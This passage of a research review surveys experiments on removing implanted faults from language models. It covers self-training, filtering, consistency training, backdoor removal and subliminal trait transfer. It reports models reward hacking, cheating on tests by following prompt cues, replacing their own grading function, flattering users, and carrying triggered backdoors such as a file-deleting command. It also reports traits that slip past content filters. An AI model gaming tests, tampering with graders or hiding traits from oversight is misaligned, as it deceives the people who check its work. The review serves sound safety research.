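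Another experiment supports the idea that the source of the answers matters. When the researchers replaced half of the faulty model's answers with answers from a clean Llama model of the same size, the reduction in cheating grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When they used answers from the much larger instruction-tuned model instead, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. Both starting figures are for training with no answers replaced, so the five-point gap between them gives a rough idea of the noise. In the more successful case, a clean model wrote half of the data, so the faulty model was only partly trained on its own outputs.

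*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that filtering had little effect when a student model wrote the text and a misaligned teacher supplied the target probabilities. Before each update, a judge discarded misaligned and incoherent answers, 15% to 20% of the total, but the teacher still supplied the target probabilities for every token in the remaining answers. After three passes through the data, a Llama student gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it.

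### Why sycophancy might be different

Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is a brittle collection of unrelated tricks, while sycophancy is one coherent habit that persists when the model is asked in different ways. As evidence, they compared answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models on the same prompts. The two models' answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

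This is suggestive, but it compares two models rather than one model's answers to varied prompts. The sycophancy prompts were also all about greatest common divisors, which leaves less room for answers to differ. A narrower set of prompts could produce the same gap even if both faults were equally coherent.

They also attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection or rewriting, because greedy self-training barely changed its average rate. Four of the five methods changed sycophancy in the direction this predicts. But in a comparison matched by model and seed, only multi-view consistency differed from greedy self-training at the usual significance threshold (p = 0.042), without correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the methods also sampled at a higher temperature than greedy decoding, so temperature and selection changed together.

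### Side effects on harmful requests and knowledge

StrongREJECT tests whether a model gives useful help with harmful requests. A higher score means more harmful help, although one passage in the paper's appendix describes the scale the other way round. The faulty models' average score rose from 0.003 before training on their own answers to 0.113 afterwards, an increase that a team measuring only the implanted fault would have missed. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

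A model can score near zero by refusing or by writing something useless. The rise could therefore mean that the models refused less, or that the first phase had damaged their ability to write detailed answers and they then regained it. The second explanation is less worrying, but either way the finished model gives more help with harmful requests.

General damage to the models might also explain some of the improvements. In one appendix table, the treated models score about 52% on the knowledge test MMLU under every label-generating method, where guessing would give 25%. In another table, which also covers 482 runs, the averages for individual models range from 25% to 42%. If the lower figures are right, some models had lost most of what they knew, and they may have cheated less because they did everything less well.

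### Correct answers from outside

Researchers compared training on outside answers with self-distillation in an unfinished 2026 technical report. They taught three models, with 3 to 20 billion weights, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a cue in the prompt. The cue was either an answer contained in grading code or a data field, or the opinion of an invented authority. The trained models followed the cue at least 98.5% of the time and almost never mentioned it.

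The team then tried five cleanup methods on the same pool of 2,000 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers from the question set, rather than from the model, cut cheating by 83% on average, with reductions between 63% and 94% for every model and cue. Self-distillation, tested on the two smaller models, cut it by 16%.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced the self-distillation method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The teacher is the same model with a correct demonstration in its prompt. The model generates the training text itself, but the demonstration adds outside information.

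This works well when the demonstration changes what the model does. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. If a faulty model keeps following its cue after seeing a correct demonstration, training on its own outputs can correct little. The technical report does attribute its limited results to a weak teacher signal. On Qwen3-4B, self-distillation cut cheating by 8% for one cue and by almost nothing for the others. On Llama-3.2-3B, it cut cheating by 70%, 23% and 11%, depending on the cue.

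GPT-OSS-20B was unusual because it followed the cues 88% to 98% of the time even before it was trained to. Fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the rate to about 10%. In this model, the cleanup mostly changed an existing tendency rather than an implanted fault.

### When every sample cheats

The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote their own answers and a program rewarded the correct ones. One of the two methods was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out, answer i receives the advantage

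A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If all eight answers to a prompt cheat, they all have the same reward. The top of the fraction is zero for each of them, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The two reinforcement-learning methods reduced cheating by 13% on average, but few runs were near that average. On Llama-3.2-3B with the grading-code cue, GRPO cut cheating by 82% and 77% with two seeds and had no effect with a third. It also had no effect on Qwen3-4B, and neither method reduced sycophancy. In every failed run, the training logs showed no answer with a nonzero advantage at any step.

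To see how rare honest answers were, the team sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, none of the models they checked ever ignored the cue. Even at 2.0, Llama ignored it on only two or three prompts, and Qwen on none. Yet the Llama model that GRPO later fixed appeared no more varied in this check than the one it failed to fix. Presumably an honest answer too rare to show up in 240 samples was enough to start the improvement.

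Raising the temperature during training helped in one case and not in others. With the data-field cue and a temperature of 1.5, GRPO removed all the measured cheating when it sampled eight answers per prompt but none when it sampled 16, although more samples should make an honest answer easier to find. The team thinks the extra samples diluted the signal.

The technical report doesn't test self-training with a filter that rejects cheating. Such a filter would leave nothing to train on when the model cheats in every sample. Africa and Mani's models were easier to treat because they still answered properly about a quarter of the time on average, which left some samples to train on.

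### Comparison with clean models and further training

The technical report also includes clean controls. The table shows how often the small models followed each cue. Preference training here means DPO, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers.

| Model | Grading code | Data field | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 33.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Clean, after ordinary capability training | 27.8% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
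| Faulty, after training on correct answers | 34.3% | 26.4% | 29.4% |
| Faulty, after preference training | 100.0% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The team describes the result of training on correct answers as erasure. The treated models' rates are close to those of the clean models, especially the ones that also had further training, which are the fairer comparison. But the treated models varied by 7 to 14 points between runs, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. The comparison also covers only behavior on questions with familiar cues.

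Another result in the technical report fits less well with erasure. Before the retraining experiments, models treated with correct answers still followed the cues on held-out questions 47% of the time on average, which is higher than every clean rate in the table. The rates had a spread of 27 points, so some models must have been far above the clean rates.

The team then gave the treated models further training that wasn't meant to bring the cheating back. In models cleaned up with correct answers, capability training (ordinary fine-tuning on outside data) lowered the average cheating rate from 47% to 33%, while preference training raised it slightly, to 52%. In models where self-distillation had failed to remove the cheating, capability training lowered the rate from 82% to 36%, and preference training raised it slightly, to 86%.

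The one large rebound was in GPT-OSS-20B. Preference training had cut its use of the data-field cue from 99% to 31%, the only case where that method worked. A second round of preference training raised it to 90.5%, close to the original model's 88.5%. A team that tested the model only after the first round would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

Harmless training therefore usually didn't bring the fault back. But none of these experiments tested relearning, because the further training didn't deliberately teach the models to cheat.

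The team also had an advantage in the cleanup that developers rarely have, because it knew which fault it had implanted and used the same kind of questions, with the same cues and corrected answers. Each fault was simple, with one recognizable cue and one wrong choice. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, also studies a fault with no recognizable cue.

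### Ten rounds without a filter

In a 2026 course project, two university students applied Zhang and colleagues' method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a small adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. In each of ten rounds, the model answered 1,024 medical prompts, and the students trained it on all the answers without checking whether the advice was good.

The share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, or from 70 to 54 of the 400 answers to eight test questions. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The rate had been zero before the medical training.

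In a second experiment, the students merged the faulty adapter into the model and trained a new, slightly larger adapter on top. Ten rounds lowered the rate from 10.2% to 5.8%. When they made the fault five times as strong before merging, ten rounds raised the rate from 15.2% to 19.0%.

They explain both results by truncation. In the mild case, they argue, bad tokens are rare enough that the sampling settings cut them off before they reach the training data. In the severe case, the bad tokens are common enough to survive, and training reinforces them. To check, they asked both models to name dinner guests from history and measured the probability that the first name would be a dictator's, which was 0.23% in the mild model and 1.58% in the severe one.

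The models' own samples don't fit this explanation well. Dictators' names made up 0.51% of the mild model's samples at the training temperature of 1.6, which makes rare tokens more likely. This was more than twice the names' ordinary probability. If those samples used the same truncation as the training data, the truncation didn't remove the names.

In the students' most striking result, multiplying the new adapter's effect by 20 after training reduced the mild model's misaligned answers from 10.2% to 0.5%. The faulty weights were still in the merged model beneath the new adapter, which may have canceled them or only outweighed them on those eight questions.

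## Sampling under one prompt and training under another

The calculations so far assumed that the model trains on each answer with the prompt that produced it. Developers can also sample answers under one prompt, filter them, and train the model to give the surviving answers to a different prompt. The model then learns from both the filter and the difference between the two prompts. Depending on the prompts, this can strengthen a fault that appears in none of the training answers, or weaken one that ordinary filtered self-training couldn't.

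### What the switch adds

The model answers under a sampling prompt, A, and a filter discards the bad answers. The developers then replace A with a training prompt, B, and fine-tune the model on the remaining answers, which makes those answers more likely under B. Both prompts contain the same user question, but A might also include an instruction to make the user feel good.

Write p_A(y) and p_B(y) for the probability of answer y under each prompt, a(y) for the chance that the filter accepts it, and Z_A for the acceptance rate under A. The target of the training is p_A(y) a(y) / Z_A. To reach it, training must multiply the probability of each answer under B by

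[a(y) / Z_A] × [p_A(y) / p_B(y)].

The first factor comes from the filter and the second from the difference between the prompts. In ordinary filtered self-training, the prompts are the same, so the second factor is 1. When the prompts differ, training favors accepted answers that are more likely under prompt A than under prompt B.

The switch even gives the training a direction when there is no filter. With p_A held fixed, the average push is

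Σ p_A(y) ∇ log p_B(y) = −∇ KL(p_A ‖ p_B).

This is zero if the prompts are the same. Otherwise it moves the model's behavior under B toward its behavior under A.

Developers use this effect on purpose in self-distillation by giving only the teacher a helpful prompt, a method that *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls context distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applied the method to medical and safety instructions and found that it worked better when the student generated the training text than when the teacher did.

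A filter on final answers can miss part of prompt A's effect. Suppose the assistant reasons in writing before it answers. Under prompt B, 10% of its responses include reasoning about pleasing the user. Half of those end in flattery, compared with 5% of the others, so 9.5% of all responses end in flattery. Under prompt A, 60% of responses include such reasoning, and the two flattery rates are the same. The filter discards every flattering answer, but 44% of the remaining responses still include reasoning about pleasing the user. If training under prompt B raises the share of responses with such reasoning to 44% and changes nothing else, flattery under B rises from 9.5% to about 25%.

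An exact fit to the kept responses would prevent this, because none of them ends in flattery. But a short training run might change the model's reasoning more than it changes the step from reasoning to answer. In this example, training would have to cut the rate of flattery after such reasoning from 50% to about 15% just to keep the overall rate where it started.

### Honest solutions that increased cheating

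Three researchers ran an experiment of this kind in 2025 on GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained a programming problem and test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write code that treated the faulty case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack.

In the sampling prompt, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and kept one that a judge model classed as honest, if there was one. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and an honest solution.

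They then trained the model on these examples in two ways and tested it on held-out problems from the same collection. When they kept the original prompt, hacking fell, as expected from ordinary filtered self-training. When they removed the encouragement to hack from the training prompt, hacking rose significantly above its original rate, even though every solution in the data was honest.

In the researchers' comparison, this produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the original prompt. One commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because a model trained with the original prompt may mostly learn to hack when told to. Comparing the two runs on honest solutions avoids this problem, since they differed only in the prompt.

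The reasoning in the training data probably explains much of the rise. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a conditional to get around the incorrect test, then decided to write the correct logic first. When a commenter asked for ten random examples, the researchers judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

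Several commenters found the result less surprising than it first looked, because the labels were perfect only for the code and the reasoning still reflected the intent that the prompt had encouraged. They suggested training on the code without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable. If hacking no longer rose, the written reasoning would be the likely cause of the original increase; otherwise, something less visible in the solutions would have to be responsible.

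Another commenter suspected that filtering had favored problems where hacking was unnatural, so the data taught the model to talk about hacking in odd places. Sampling ten responses per problem limits this effect, because a problem drops out only if all ten are hacks. Judge error is also unlikely to explain the rise, because the researchers first saw it in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, where the model picked between an honest program and a special-cased one.

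They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, which those models had not generated themselves. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. Every model still hacked more after training without the encouraging prompt than after training with it. Similarly, in the flattery example, copying the 44% rate leads an assistant that thinks about pleasing the user 10% of the time to do so more often, and one that does so 60% of the time to do so less.

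The experiment used one kind of programming task and a small dataset, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But it does show that a training example can be harmful even if its final answer is honest.

Outcome filters can miss the early stages of a fault even when sampling and training use the same prompt. In another project, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with reinforcement learning and left a loophole that let the model replace its grading function. Without countermeasures, the model cheated on about 79% of held-out problems. A perfect filter that dropped every successful cheat from training cut this to 0.9%. But responses that replaced the grader and also solved the problem correctly still passed the filter, and they became more common during training. Penalizing the cheats instead of dropping them kept cheating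 near zero.

### Moving good answers to worse prompts

The same mechanism can reduce a fault if the model behaves better under A than under B. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as recontextualization. The developer samples answers under a prompt that brings out good behavior, then trains the model to give those answers to a prompt that asks for bad behavior. For example, a developer could sample business advice under an instruction to be blunt and train the model to give the same advice when the prompt asks for praise. Inoculation prompting, a related method, also trains the model under a prompt that asks for the bad behavior.

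Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to misleading cues in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (BCT). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, then added a hint that the user favored a particular option and trained the model to give its original response anyway. They chose the favored option at random, so it was sometimes right, which taught the model to ignore the hint. If the favored option had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

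The model wrote all the answers, and nobody checked whether they were correct. Without a filter, the direction of the training had to come from the switch of prompts. A control model trained on its own answers to the unchanged questions shows what further training on its own outputs does without the switch.

The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favored it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. Training used only the first cue, and all the test questions came from datasets not used in training.

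| Cue | Before training | Self-training control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes a wrong argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The fall from 23 to 3 on the trained cue is much larger than the control's fall to 16, so most of it came from switching prompts. The gains on untrained cues suggest that the model learned something broader than ignoring one sentence. Chua and colleagues used dozens of wordings of the hint in training. When they used only one, the average reduction on untrained cues shrank from 37% to 20%.

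However, the trained model was no more consistent than before when the researchers reworded the questions themselves. BCT also needs a prompt without the cue, which is impossible when the cue is the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Training also lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake.

### Copying internal activity instead of answers

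Irpan and colleagues wanted to know whether making the model process the two prompts alike would work better. They first copied the activations from a clean prompt (one without the cue) into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while it read the version with the cue. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

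Activation consistency training (ACT) aims to build this effect into the weights. It minimizes the average of

‖h(B) − h₀(A)‖²

over the model's layers and over the words that the two prompts share at the end. Here, h(B) is the activation of the model in training on the prompt with the cue, and h₀(A) is that of the original model on the clean prompt. The model doesn't train on any answers.

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer.

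| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The methods did about equally well on the Gemma models, but the gains were small on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five models. When the researchers trained Gemini on older answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, its resistance to wrong suggestions fell to 81.4%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, accuracy fell only to 89.1%.

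They also tried both methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get answers the model would normally refuse to give. This time they filtered the requests, keeping only those the model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But both methods also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT.

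BCT and ACT appear to work differently inside the model. In the sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the activations on clean and cued prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. If the model no longer detected the cue, it should process the two prompts more similarly. The result fits better with a model that detects the cue and overrides it, which would be closer to suppression than removal. The distance between activations doesn't show what the added difference represents, though. ACT brought the activations closer together, but Irpan and colleagues didn't test whether sycophancy returned more easily after one method than the other.

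### When the clean answers have the same fault

Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani applied them to their models with implanted faults, running each method 20 times on each fault. The table shows the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, and the share of runs in which the rate fell.

| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 (95%) | −55.2 (100%) |
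| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 (95%) | −17.2 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 (70%) | +9.5 (30%) |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 (35%) | +18.8 (10%) |

These were the largest falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment in the study. Emergent misalignment started at about 18% and nearly disappeared in the tests, but a substantial amount of reward hacking remained, down from about 76%.

Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to how the models behaved before consistency training. Irpan and colleagues had used ordinary models, whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic. The models with implanted sycophancy often gave sycophantic clean answers too, so consistency training spread the behavior further. In the formula, p_A already included sycophantic answers, and nothing removed them.

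This explanation is plausible, but their printed example complicates it. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion to agree with. The other version has a user propose 14, which is incorrect, and ask whether it is right. Perhaps the model opened even its clean answers with praise or confirmation, which would become agreement with an error once training paired those answers with the second prompt. Africa and Mani did find that the sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise. Measuring each fault's rate on the clean prompts before training would test their explanation directly.

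The emergent misalignment example raises a different problem. In the clean prompt, the user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. In the other version, the user adds that they are willing to take significant risks. A good adviser would take that into account, so training a model to give the same answer to both prompts could reduce reckless advice partly by teaching the model to ignore relevant information.

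### Finding good answers in another context

When a model almost never gives a good answer under prompt B, ordinary filtered self-training has almost nothing to keep. Sampling under prompt A and training under B avoids this problem as long as the model gives good answers under A, because the training target depends on the acceptance rate under A. For the models that followed a cheating cue in every sample, asking the same questions without the cue would probably have produced honest answers to train on.

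The clearest case is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model may behave badly almost every time the trigger is present, but normally without it. Developers can therefore use the model's own normal outputs as training data and don't need a clean model to copy from.

*TMT* (2026) tried this on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers planted three backdoors, with triggers such as a white patch in the image or a "toxic box" among the objects. A frozen copy of the backdoored model then chose actions in a simulation without the trigger. The researchers repeated the same actions in a matching simulation with the trigger, and trained a second copy to choose those actions in both simulations. The table shows how often the robot completed its assigned task.

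| Backdoor | Trigger absent, before | Trigger absent, after | Trigger present, before | Trigger present, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 95.5% |

After training, the trigger made almost no difference to task success. The evaluation measured only task success in simulation, and the paper calls it preliminary. The training also requires inputs that contain the trigger, so someone has to find the trigger first.

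Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine the same kind of training with a search for the trigger in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They worked with language models that fill in many blanked-out tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, adding "Please" to a request could make the model output a command that deletes files. Their method, UNMASK, blanks out each word of a prompt in turn to find one that strongly affects the answer but is hard to predict from the surrounding words.

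After UNMASK finds the trigger, it uses 512 ordinary prompts to train the model to make the same predictions with the trigger as the original model makes without it. A second training term keeps the predictions on clean prompts from changing. Across 40 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. The most persistent backdoors were those that made models ignore their safety training, where 4% to 5% of attacks still succeeded. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) proposes a similar remedy for image generators, which also produce normal images when the trigger is removed from the prompt.

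By contrast, the papers that introduced the two attacks in the UNMASK study both reported that fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoors intact. Clean data contains no examples with the trigger, so the training did little to change how the model responds to it. UNMASK can supply those examples only after the detector has received an input with the trigger. If a model has a second backdoor whose trigger hasn't yet appeared, the original model's clean behavior doesn't reveal it, and copying that behavior may leave the second backdoor in place.

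## Traits that survive a filter on content

Training on honest programs made GPT-4o-mini cheat more, probably because the reasoning written beside the code still showed an intention to pass the tests. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait by training on a teacher model's text even when the text has no visible connection to the trait, so filtering by content gives no reason to reject it.

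### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student, a second copy of the same model, on the remaining answers without the system prompt. The student often came to prefer owls too.

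Other teams have since repeated the experiment with open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. Training raised this to as much as 50.4% when they kept the model's default system prompt.

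Training on numbers might shift a model's favorite animal regardless of which model generated them. To rule this out, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) matched each student with a control trained on numbers from the unbiased model. With Pythia-160M, a small open model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control did. Among those students, the median lead over the matched control was 35 percentage points.

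They also replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher's answers began with each number. In Pythia models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, but in OLMo-1B, another open model, they produced only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models shuffled the numbers across answers and lost most of the effect, so what carries the signal seems to vary between models. Where frequencies carry it, a filter that judges answers one at a time can't detect it, because no single list looks suspicious.

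The numbers could still have hidden meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for instance, because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. Noise should weaken meaningful links, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Accidental connections inside the network therefore probably account for much of the transfer.

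### Why the student moves toward the teacher

Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher then changes by a small amount d. Write f(θ) for the network's outputs on some unrelated input, and J for the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each weight at θ₀. For small d,

f(θ₀ + d) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jd.

The student trains to match the teacher's outputs by reducing ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)‖². At θ₀ the gradient of this error is −JᵀJd, so a first step of size η moves the student's weights by

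s = η JᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss L, so that d = −ε∇L, the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)‖Jd‖², so the student gets better at the teacher's task without training on it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a network with separate outputs for the task and for matching the teacher.

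A similar calculation covers sampled text that has passed a filter. Let q be the distribution of answers that the unchanged model would produce after filtering. Compared with a control trained on those answers, a student trained on the teacher's filtered answers gets an extra average push. To first order, the inner product of this push with d is

Var_q[d · ∇ log p(y)],

the variance of d · ∇ log p(y) over the kept answers. A variance can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change multiplied the probabilities of all the kept answers by the same factor. A filter can shrink the pull toward the teacher by discarding the most telling answers, but it can't reverse the pull.

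These results assume identical starting weights, a small change in the teacher and a single small step of plain gradient descent. They also assume squared error or an average over many samples. Real training takes thousands of steps, often with an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, and this rescaling can break the guarantee.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens after the first training step. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits and had three spare outputs that the task didn't use. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

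On 78% of the steps, the gradient for matching the spare outputs pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient for recognizing digits. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But when the researchers removed this component from the student's steps, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

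If Jd is zero, the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the chosen inputs, and nothing transfers. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, came close to this case with the ordinary networks they used for comparison. Their teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals while still recognizing digits, and the student copied only the teacher's outputs for digits. A small fully connected network picked up about 41% of the confusion, but two convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none.

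The derivation concerns a teacher whose weights have changed. In the owl experiment, the teacher and student have the same weights, but the teacher's outputs are sampled under one system prompt and the student is trained on them under another. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) link the two cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

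### Low-rank adapters and the amount of data

Whether the effect matters in practice depends partly on how developers train. Most experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to train an adapter. LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. Their width is called the rank, and a higher rank gives the adapter more freedom. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect.

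Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the weak results at low ranks came from using one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained named it 3% of the time. The 3% figure agrees with Nief and colleagues' result for full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

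Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many free weights can memorize a small set of lists one by one. They suggest that with more lists or fewer free weights, the student can more easily learn a single simple change that accounts for all the lists, and that this change also transfers the preference. Penalties on large weights had the same effect as a lower adapter rank. Developers often use adapters and penalties to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much, but here both made the unwanted change larger.

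*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used 100,000 lists and a model that handles both images and text. Training multiplied the probability of the teacher's trait by about 48 on average at rank 8 and still by about 31 at rank 256. The disagreement over rank therefore seems to come from differences in learning rates and amounts of data.

Studies disagree on whether traits transfer without an adaptive optimizer. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, while Nief and colleagues, according to Feng and colleagues, found about as much as with an adaptive optimizer. Both teams used about 10,000 examples. Feng and colleagues got transfer from plain gradient descent with 100,000 distinct lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with plain gradient descent when they trained all the weights of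 Pythia-160M. Transfer clearly does not require an adaptive optimizer, but it is still unclear why the two results at about 10,000 examples differ.

Nief and colleagues also found that how often the trait appears depends on the system prompt. The correction about learning rates doesn't affect this result, because Feng and colleagues tested their students under the prompt used in training. In one of Nief and colleagues' runs, Qwen was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under its usual prompt. A team that tested only the usual prompt would have found no sign of the preference.

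### Teachers and students with different weights

The derivation shows that shared starting weights are enough for transfer under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between different base models, and Hadley and Gultepe argue that shared starting weights are required. But in their noise experiment, the teacher and student always started from the same weights, so it didn't test this requirement.

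Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Learning Through Noise*, using small networks that recognize digits. Giving the student new random weights in its hidden layers weakened the transfer but didn't eliminate it if the networks had enough spare outputs. Compatible output layers mattered more. When the researchers randomized the layer that turns internal activity into digit classes, the student did no better than chance.

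Tang and colleagues varied the starting point in language models. "Starting weights" in the table means the random weights before pretraining, so only the first row meets the condition in the derivation. The last column gives the median percentage-point lead over the matched control among students that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
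| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the small effects are unlikely to be chance. When both properties differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while random relabeling of the runs produced more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. But a study that counts sampled answers could easily miss a lead of 0.8 points, so Cloud and colleagues' negative results may be compatible with these findings. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to require long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

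Blank and colleagues offer a reason why numbers transmit traits so poorly between different models. A steering vector taken from one model made that model better at predicting its own biased numbers, but helped much less, or even hurt, with numbers from another model.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through number lists, apparently because filters miss some of the content that carries them. In the phantom transfer experiment described by Feng and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference for the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. Fixed rules and a judge model given the target preference then remove every answer they flag as suspicious. Students from other families still acquired the preference from the remaining answers. Follow-up work found that judges and human readers could often identify the preference in those answers, so the filter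 had missed some content, whereas number lists may have no such content to find.

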